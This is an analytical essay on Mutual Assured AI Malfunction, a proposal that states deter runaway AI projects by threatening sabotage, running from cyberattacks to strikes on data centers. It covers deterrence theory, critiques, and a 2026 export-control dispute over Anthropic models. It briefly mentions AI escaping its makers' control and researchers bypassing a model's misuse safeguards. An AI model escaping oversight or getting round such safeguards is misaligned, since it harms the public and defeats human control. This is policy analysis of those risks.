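# Threats of foreign sabotage as deterrence against a runaway AI project

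## What must a threat do to deter anyone?

Some writers on AI policy believe that governments could restrain a dangerous AI project abroad by threatening to sabotage it. If a company came close to building an AI system that could overpower other states, a foreign government would threaten to wreck the project, by hacking or, as a last resort, by missile, unless the company held back. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, published the best-known version of the idea in March 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether such a threat would work is a question about deterrence, which strategists have studied closely since the early years of nuclear weapons. Their concepts are well developed, but the application to AI so far rests almost entirely on argument.

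### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, one that tries to build the most capable system yet, needs tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, data centers to house them, and as much electricity as a city uses. Engineers use the chips for a training run, which adjusts billions of numbers over weeks or months until the program's output fits an enormous body of text and other data. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the system.

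The staff then keep improving the model through further training and through software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even the developers cannot fully foresee what this later work will add. An outsider who wanted to stop the project could in principle target any of its parts. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan identifies energy supplies, data centers and access to advanced chips as things a rival might credibly threaten.

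Foreign governments might fear a runaway AI project whether it succeeds or goes wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, describes the fear of success. A company might hand its research over entirely to AI systems that design their successors, which MAIM's proponents call an intelligence recursion. It might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and leave every rival behind. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics, doubt that one state could gain such a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. The article replies that research at machine speed could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Much of the case for MAIM depends on this forecast of how fast automated research would compound.

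The other fear is that nobody would control the result. AI Frontiers notes that humans would supervise very little during a recursion, and the damage from a system that escaped its makers would cross borders. Even allies of the host state (the state in whose territory and under whose law the company mainly operates) would have cause for alarm. A project is a runaway if its owner may soon hold a lead that no one can challenge or may lose control of its system.

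Lonergan treats AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, and superintelligence as something that may never arrive. She may be right, but for deterrence it is enough that a government capable of cyberattacks and missile strikes believes superintelligence is a danger.

### Deterrence and compellence

To deter people is to persuade them not to act by convincing them that the act would fail or do them more harm than good. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025) similarly defines deterrence as using coercion to convince an adversary not to commit aggression. The idea comes from criminology. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, supposed that criminals weigh the likely punishment against the likely gain, and proposed the word "determent" for punishment's discouraging effect. The standard example in the Cold War was the Western garrison in West Berlin, whose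 presence signaled to the Soviet Union that attacking the city would mean war with the United States.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, a word he coined. A deterrent threat aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while a compellent threat aims to make the adversary do something, such as withdraw from territory it has seized. Schelling illustrated the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to approach so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

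Compellence is therefore harder than deterrence. The side making the demand has to move first, often by starting to inflict harm and continuing until the other side yields. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall indefinitely. The target has to give way publicly, whereas a state that heeds a deterrent threat can claim it never meant to act. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began with deterrence and turned into compellence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba, and when the warning failed, President Kennedy had to get the missiles out. On Schelling's reading, his naval blockade succeeded partly because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. The navy could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its ships would sail on.

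The distinction between deterrence and compellence matters for AI because companies are already developing it. A government that warns them against fully automated research before any of them has begun it is trying to deter them. Once a company has begun, a demand to switch the system off looks more like compellence, which is how Schelling described any threat meant to stop something an opponent is already doing.

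Strategists also distinguish general deterrence, a standing warning that holds for years, from immediate deterrence, which tries to prevent a particular attack in a crisis. They have usually thought general deterrence is easier, since most of the time nobody is tempted to attack. Lonergan suspects that new technologies make immediate deterrence the easier kind. States have had little success deterring hostile hacking in general but more success deterring specific cyberattacks, and she thinks AI may follow the same pattern.

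All of this theory is hard to test, because a country that holds back after a threat might have held back anyway. Schelling himself conceded that no one could be sure NATO had kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally well enough to repel an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded, as economic sanctions against an invader might. In the case of AI, an evident ability to ruin a training run is deterrence by denial, and a threat to cut off the host state's trade is deterrence by punishment.

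Most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. An invader can see the troops in its path and expect them to fight, whereas a government that has threatened punishment may reconsider when the time comes, especially if it expects retaliation. Sabotage is also a form of denial, but it may not share this advantage, because a saboteur has to attack someone else's property on foreign soil rather than defend a position, and can reconsider before doing so.

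### Red lines, credibility and assurance

A red line is the act or threshold that triggers the threatened response. Kennedy drew one on 22 October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. A vague line may fail to deter. The United States did not make plain that it would fight for South Korea in 1950 or for Kuwait in 1990, and both attackers could hope for a quick conquest without a decisive American response. Clear lines are still vulnerable to salami tactics, which Schelling discussed. An opponent advances in steps, each too small to justify the response, until there is little left to defend.

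The target also has to believe the threat. McCallion, like most writers, says this requires belief in both the threatening state's capability and its will. Capability is the means to carry out the threat. A state with accurate long-range missiles, for example, can strike a foreign data center. Will is the resolve to carry out the threat despite the harm the state may suffer as a result, and the same state may lack it if the data center's host state has missiles too.

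A state's will to carry out a threat is much harder to demonstrate than its ability to do so. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. He also cited Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the London police leave a maker of explosives alone because he carries a bomb and they believe he would set it off if they tried to arrest him. The bomb would kill him too, but it protects him as long as the police believe he would use it. A state's threat can deter in the same way, even if carrying it out would badly hurt that state.

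However, governments that want to look responsible cannot easily pass for fanatics. Schelling's remedy was to give up options in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan for a fight. States do something similar when they sign defense treaties or station troops where an attack would kill them. Later research has cast doubt on another Cold War belief, that a state which backs down once loses its credibility everywhere. Leaders seem to judge credibility mostly by what the other side has at stake in the current dispute.

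A threat also needs an assurance that the attack won't come if the target complies. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." In the AI case, a government would have to convince a company that its data centers will be safe as long as it stays on the permitted side of the line. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling writes more generally that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behavior. A target that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back and may well hurry.

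### Preemption, prevention and nuclear deterrence

When a threat fails, the state that made it has to decide whether to attack. A preemptive attack forestalls an imminent blow, as when a state sees its rival fueling missiles and fires first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Politicians blur the two, since preemption is easier to defend. The encyclopedia article *Preemptive Strike* argues that an Israeli strike on Iraq was not preemptive because Iraq posed no imminent threat to Israel. It similarly criticizes the American national security strategy of 2002 for calling for action even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. Sabotage of an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because training a model is not an attack on anyone. It would be preemptive only if the system were on the verge of hostile use or escape.

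The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), each superpower could expect during the Cold War that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike, and this expectation played a central part in keeping the two from total war.

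MAD depends on a secure second strike. If one side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a single blow, it would have a motive to do so in a crisis, and the other side would have a motive to launch before it lost them. A state whose missiles would survive, for instance on submarines the enemy cannot find, can afford to wait. The need for a secure second strike is one reason governments might see advanced AI as a threat to their existence. The MIRI essay's example of a decisive advantage is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Lonergan, however, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help armed forces deceive one another, which would keep arsenals hard to find and nuclear deterrence intact.

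### Seven conditions for success

Abecassis's essay for MIRI lists conditions for deterrence, drawing on works such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. (The essay is part of a series that presents its authors' views, not those of the whole institute.) Three of his conditions concern the red line, two the credibility of the threat, and two the target's own calculation. He explains his terms using the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which can also illustrate the conditions.

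1. **The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.** China could hardly conquer Taiwan without a large-scale attack, and that attack is the implicit line.
2. **The deterring side can monitor the red line.** An invasion fleet is difficult to hide.
3. **The deterring side can communicate the red line clearly.** The United States is deliberately ambiguous about its response, but Beijing can be in little doubt about which act would provoke one.
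4. **The deterring side's capability is credible.** Chinese leaders must think that American forces and sanctions could do serious damage.
5. **The deterring side's will is credible.** They must also think that an American president would accept heavy losses for an island far from home.
6. **The potency of the threat exceeds the potential net gains.** The harm that Beijing expects has to outweigh what it hopes to get from holding Taiwan.
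7. **The target responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.** Perfect rationality is unnecessary, but the leadership has to take the consequences into account when it decides.

Each condition depends on what the target believes. A state with excellent missiles fails the fourth condition if its adversary thinks they do not work. The sixth depends heavily on how the target sees its alternatives. In 1941, Japan's leaders believed that their alternatives to war with the stronger United States led to national ruin, so they went to war despite a threat that would have stopped a government motivated only by greed.

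The list does not include assurance as a separate condition. It could be part of the sixth, since a target that expects to be attacked anyway loses little more by crossing the line. But Schelling treated assurance as half of the threat, and there is some reason to keep it separate. A state can watch its red line closely and have both the missiles and the resolve to use them, yet still fail to deter an adversary that doesn't believe holding back will keep it safe.

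## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will fear a rival's monopoly on superintelligence enough to act against it, and that expecting this response should discourage any government from seeking one. Deterrence is one of three parts of their plan for the United States, alongside making the country more competitive in AI and keeping dangerous systems away from rogue actors.

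### The argument for MAIM

The starting premise is that a rival's superintelligence endangers every other state, whether or not the rival can control it. A state that kept control could use tireless AI scientists and engineers to develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them. Promises would do little to reassure those states. In their September 2025 AI Frontiers reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the nonprofit Hendrycks directs, the Center for AI Safety, argue that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

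The premise is about what governments believe, so it could hold even if the danger were imaginary. Foreign leaders might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling," in which the owner of powerful AI uses its advantage to end their country's existence as an independent power. That fear may grow as AI improves, even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive the attempt. He still thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI.

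The next premise is that rivals who believe this will not wait, because a government that held off until the superintelligence was running might no longer be able to do anything about it. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis have questioned whether governments have that much foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that not much is needed, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. There is a little evidence for this. In *We’re all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) mentions that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a minister can worry about American AI without being ready to sabotage it. China might also hold back because it counted on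 catching up or feared the American response. Delaney puts the chance that China would act at about 60% if it expected to lose its power.

The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company can reduce these weaknesses, but doing so takes time and uses money that could have bought chips. Rivals could also attack during the years it would take to build an underground data center. It is harder to tell whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it, a question that critics discuss at length.

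If the premises are right, any state that tries to gain an AI monopoly must expect another state to disable its project before it succeeds. The arrangement is mutual because no contender can protect itself from sabotage. China's data centers are as exposed as America's, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, can still threaten both.

Delaney thinks the argument also requires the United States to back down after a Chinese attack rather than risk a world war, and he puts the chance of that at about 60% too. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly a 25% chance that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. This is an organized guess. It treats the three steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. He also treats the United States as a single decision-maker,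 while acknowledging that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI there.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. If obeying a MAIM threat means halting the AI program, a state loses the program by obeying, which is the same penalty it faces for defying the threat. A determined state might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly objects that the harm is too small to deter a state bent on superintelligence.

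Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers. They would tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, so that a state could avoid it by developing AI more safely rather than giving it up. They also argue that a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. The first answer seems better to me, although it works only if the safer methods are attractive enough that the state does not feel it has surrendered. The second is an argument that MAIM would be useful even when it failed to deter.

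### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, which they distinguish from today's use of AI to assist human researchers. In their illustration, a company builds one AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, then makes 10,000 copies that work around the clock.

Multiplying the two numbers gives the labor of a million researchers. They would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues assume that progress speeds up only tenfold, which fits a decade of AI progress into a year. If a company starts the year three months ahead of its nearest rival and speeds up tenfold while the rival does not, the company ends the year nine years and three months ahead, measured at the old pace.

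The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and the rival could respond, for example by stealing the leading model or starting a recursion of its own. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that rapid, incautious development makes the developer more likely to lose control, in which case it gains no lasting advantage over anyone. These are reasons to doubt that a recursion would let one state dominate the others, but the others would still have cause for concern.

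Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the companies themselves take the idea seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become durable once AI systems help make smarter AI systems. Executives have an interest in making their products sound momentous, but a foreign government can't safely assume they are wrong. People disagree about how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence and whether outsiders would notice in time.

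### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. They do not imagine that a government would begin with missiles. Their escalation ladder runs from spying to war:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. This damages nothing, but a government that skipped it would not know what to attack, or whether to attack at all.
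2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly interfere with the project, so that the finished system performs worse than its developers expected. The developers may take the trouble for an ordinary technical failure.
3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker disrupts a data center or its power supply and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. Kinetic attacks. If hacking fails, some leaders may consider striking data centers by physical force. The authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
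5. Broader hostilities. In the worst case a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or turns to the military escalation ladders that already exist between great powers.

Escalating in steps leaves room for bargaining. A government that has suffered a limited cyberattack can still stop its project before anything worse happens, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early attacks can show a rival where the red line is when talking has failed. By then, however, deterrence has turned into compellence, which means pressing a rival to stop something it has already started. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because developers who mistake it for a software bug will fix the bug and continue.

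### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition because it requires no treaty, only that states recognize their situation. The second claim is that states should maintain this condition and make it more stable. Delaney calls these descriptive and normative MAIM.

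A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might expect China to attack American data centers and think this would be a disaster, while someone else might wish that governments would restrain one another this way but doubt that they would dare. In Delaney's analysis, the case for the recommendation depends on how a person compares three futures: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a long joint slowdown under threat of sabotage, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People will accept more risk of war to get a long pause if they think it nearly impossible to make superintelligence safe without one than if they expect safety research to succeed anyway.

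MAIM's proponents deny advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM, such as the danger of a premature attack based on poor intelligence, are really complaints about the race to superintelligence, which would create the same danger without MAIM. This defense depends on whether states would attack one another's data centers anyway. If they would, it makes sense to agree on some rules. If they would otherwise have left the data centers alone, persuading them to prepare for sabotage adds a danger.

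### How states would maintain it

Hendrycks and colleagues want to model such rules for AI on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses. Each side feared that a rival with good enough defenses might be tempted to strike first, so both agreed to stay vulnerable.

Most obviously, they want states not to harden their AI projects, for instance by moving them into bunkers. Threats of sabotage can't deter a project that nobody can sabotage. Even a rumor of such a bunker could alarm rivals into attacking while they still can.

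"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that states make their escalation ladders clear to one another. If both sides know that a cyberattack on a training run is a limited response to a particular project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. The paper favors improving governments' means of cyberattack because a government with good options short of missiles is less likely to use missiles. It also recommends building large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

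Other measures are meant to keep states from attacking the wrong target. Most data centers run ordinary services, and a state that cannot tell these from a bid for superintelligence might attack both. Inspections would help, but companies and governments are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do much of the inspecting. Such a system would examine the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing any secrets. The technology is speculative. A joint off-switch, which is more ambitious still, would let rival states halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

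Governments will find staying vulnerable the hardest part of this program to accept. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that the United States deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging its AI by committing to responses such as economic sanctions. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to threaten sabotage. Delaney notes that people who favor an American race over MAIM should want hardened data centers and a credible promise of severe retaliation, while those who prefer MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

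Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to see the project and sabotage it. Nobody has shown how a company could reliably keep its security within that range, particularly when AI is changing what hackers can do.

### The difference from nuclear deterrence

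MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, although the names are similar and its proponents encourage the comparison. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, the threatened attack would come before the event that everyone fears, while superintelligence is still being built. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption, although most such attacks would strictly be preventive.

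This distinction is their answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who had objected that MAIM lacks two strengths of nuclear deterrence, reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs neither. If a company expects its training runs to fail whenever it attempts a recursion, it has a reason not to attempt one, whoever causes the failures. Their argument also implies, though they don't say so, that a state doesn't need second-strike forces, because it would carry out its threat before its rival has a decisive weapon.

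The clarification was useful because the original paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, had been less careful. Its conclusion referred to a "retaliatory response", which suggests the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja later rejected.

The argument does not fully answer the objection. An anonymous attack can make a project fail, but the victim doesn't know whose demands to meet, and the attacker can't easily assure the victim that meeting them would end the attacks. Second-strike nuclear forces may also matter to MAIM, because a state that openly attacks data centers in a nuclear-armed country would still rely on its own arsenal to discourage severe retaliation.

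Nuclear deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement. Even that may be optimistic if AI changes too fast for rivals to settle into a routine. The columnist Andreas Kluth does not discuss MAIM, but in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* he argues that the stable deterrence of the Cold War is too hopeful a model for AI. He prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

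### Related proposals

The idea of deterrence between AI powers is older than MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival powers threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure, so that each is safe enough to coexist with the others. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, because the threat protects data centers instead of putting them at risk.

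Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a more drastic proposal in his 2023 *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, including those run by their own armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the member countries would threaten to destroy it by airstrike. The trade press focused on the airstrikes, as in Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

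Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional weapons and was not proposing the first use of nuclear ones. He also wanted the commitment to be unmistakable, so that no nuclear-armed holdout would expect the other countries to back down and then have its data center bombed. MAIM and Yudkowsky's plan both resort to attacking a data center if all else fails, but they rely on different motives. He told governments not to treat the matter as a conflict between national interests, since everyone would die together, while Hendrycks and colleagues count on national interest to make the threat believable. His plan also differs in requiring a treaty first, which the threat of attack would then enforce.

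Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe a situation closer to MAIM and call it Threat of Sabotage. Countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that develops AI beyond a low level they will tolerate. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Barnett and Scher think this might come about by default, without cooperation. They are less sure that it would last, because rivals would have to detect a forbidden project and respond to it within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

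They do not recommend this situation either. They roughly rate it as having a high risk of war, a medium risk that humans lose control of AI, and a low risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists. They favor building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which they call an Off Switch, and eventually using it to halt frontier development. Their reason is that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, both might still rush toward superintelligence for the money.

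Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build AGI, which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. (In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build it.) They treat deterrence as an alternative, in which a state that declines to race threatens to sabotage any attempt by a rival to reach AGI first.

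Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to set out the case against racing. According to those who favor racing, two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because an early lead may not bring domination. If both race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

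They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is never worse than holding back. It does equally well if the other state holds back, and better, by 1 to 0, if the other state races. A cautious state therefore needs a way to change its rival's choice. A credible threat of sabotage would do this by lowering the payoff for racing alone below 3. If both states faced such a threat, each would do best to hold back, provided it expected the other to do the same.

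Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless recommend deterrence only hesitantly and prefer international cooperation. They expect threats to slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. They also point out that MAIM can deter only leaders who believe in it, since a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not expect anyone to bomb a data center over it.

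## Whom does the threat address when a company runs the project?

MAIM is a theory about governments, and Delaney restates it as a set of claims about countries. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that corporations finance the leading AI projects. In the United States, a few companies decide what to train and how far to automate their research, so the threat can deter them only if it influences those decisions.

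A foreign state could put pressure on such a company in two ways. It could do so indirectly, by threatening the host state, which then restrains the company, or directly, by threatening the company's own data centers, staff, suppliers or foreign sites. The two overlap, because a missile that hits a company's main data center also hits the host's territory. But with an indirect threat, the host state has to give way first, while a direct threat is aimed at making the company itself give way.

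### The indirect route

The indirect route works only if the host believes the threat, is willing to yield to it and is able to restrain the company, and the company obeys. The table gives each step an invented probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Invented probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The host believes the threat | 80% | 80% |
| The host is willing to yield | 60% | 48% |
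| The host is able to restrain the company | 80% | 38% |
| The company obeys | 90% | 35% |

Every step is more likely than not, but the threat restrains the company only about one time in three. If the government ran the project itself, only the first two steps would matter, and the threat would work 48% of the time. If the host government had to restrain three companies, and its success with each were independent, the threat would work only 18% of the time. That figure is too low, since a government that can stop one company can probably stop the others in the same way, but it still has to stop them all.

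The weakest step affects the overall probability most. Raising the host's willingness from 60% to 90% would increase that probability from 35% to 52%, while making the company's obedience certain would increase it only to 38%. The real probabilities could be quite different, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

A host government may find it hard to judge the threat because it doesn't know what its own company is doing. If a foreign government warned that a company was about to start an intelligence recursion, the host's officials would probably ask the company, which would have a strong incentive to deny it.

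The host government's willingness to act looks like the bigger problem. A government that runs its own AI project can satisfy a deterrent threat by not starting the forbidden work. When a company runs the project, the government has to find a legal power to restrain it, use that power against one of the country's most valuable firms, and check that the firm complies. So even if the company has not crossed the red line, the demand on the host government resembles compellence, which Schelling considered harder than deterrence.

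Abecassis makes a related point in his essay for MIRI. Because private firms drive AI development, a government may decide that the safest course is to let them continue toward superintelligence, fearing that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. A foreign threat might even strengthen this fear, since the rival evidently thinks the company is doing well.

A host government that wanted to yield to the threat could do so quietly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department does not publish these "is-informed" letters, and it has sent them fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A government could use a similar private order to restrain an AI company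 without admitting that a rival had pressed it to. But the foreign state needs to know that the company has stopped, and a secret order gives it no evidence of that.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to restrain their companies without waiting for a threat. In an essay for the magazine Persuasion, he proposes an international agreement whose members would prohibit superintelligence at home and deter outsiders with measures such as export controls and sanctions. A host government with such a law would already have decided to restrain its companies, and could enforce the law without seeming to obey a rival. This would remove much of the indirect route's weakness, but only in countries that had agreed to the prohibition.

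### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best recent evidence about a host's leverage comes from a dispute in June 2026 between the US government and Anthropic. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'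 nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic did so under protest. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days.

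In this case the last two steps of the indirect route worked. The company thought the order was mistaken and lost its newest products because of it, but obeyed the same day. The government also moved fast. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. That same month, another AI developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

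The government also gained a better view of Anthropic's work, because the company promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and technical staff to help evaluate them. Such an arrangement could help a host government judge a foreign warning for itself, although it would not necessarily reveal how the company was automating its research.

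Washington might not be able to stop a runaway project as easily, for two reasons. First, the letter restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and American employees could still use the restricted models. A company that wanted to hand its research over to AI systems would not need customers, at least for a while. It would need chips, electricity and a small staff, and an export-control law may not cover any of these if they are all American.

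The other reason is that the order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds it novel to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology and to treat remote access to one as an export. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In a crisis lasting days, however, it might not matter much whether a court would eventually have ruled for the company.

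The US government acted on its own fears about hacking, not in response to a foreign threat, so the case is not evidence of whether it would do the same to satisfy China. The case does show how quickly a government's attitude can change. As Just Security notes, the Trump administration had boasted of its hands-off approach, and in 2025 it announced that it would rescind an earlier rule on AI exports because the rule would stifle innovation.

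Anthropic's obedience looks less automatic in light of an earlier dispute, in which it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on what the Miami Herald called "a national security blacklist." Anthropic therefore resisted the government when it was a customer, but obeyed when it acted as a regulator. Many companies would probably do the same, which suggests that a legal order would serve a host government better than even a forceful request.

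### The direct route

If threats don't sway the host government, a foreign state could threaten the company instead. In some ways a company is an easier target. It has no armed forces, so the foreign state only has to worry about retaliation by the host. The company also depends on engineers, who can resign, and lenders, who can refuse to finance a data center that a foreign government has threatened to destroy. Commercial insurance policies commonly exclude acts of war, so the owners or their creditors would bear the loss.

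Shareholders might be particularly nervous. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public in the United States. A company selling shares this way has to warn buyers of serious risks to its business, and a credible threat of sabotage would surely be one. So a threat could make a project more expensive before anyone attacked it.

Foreign sites are even more exposed. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon pledged $5.3 billion for data centers in Saudi Arabia. On March 31, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies in the region and warned that they would consider them "legitimate targets" for their suspected support of American intelligence, according to Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society.

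But the sites that are easiest to hit are not always essential to the project. If a company trains its most advanced model in Texas, destroying its data center in Abu Dhabi would punish the company without stopping the project. Executives who expected superintelligence within a year might accept the loss. To stop the project, the foreign state would have to disable the computers used for training or research, which are likely to be in the company's home country, where the host government protects them.

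Threats to suppliers have the opposite fault of affecting too many parties. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Disabling either would slow every frontier project, probably including the attacker's. It would also draw Taiwan or the Netherlands into a dispute with another country's AI company.

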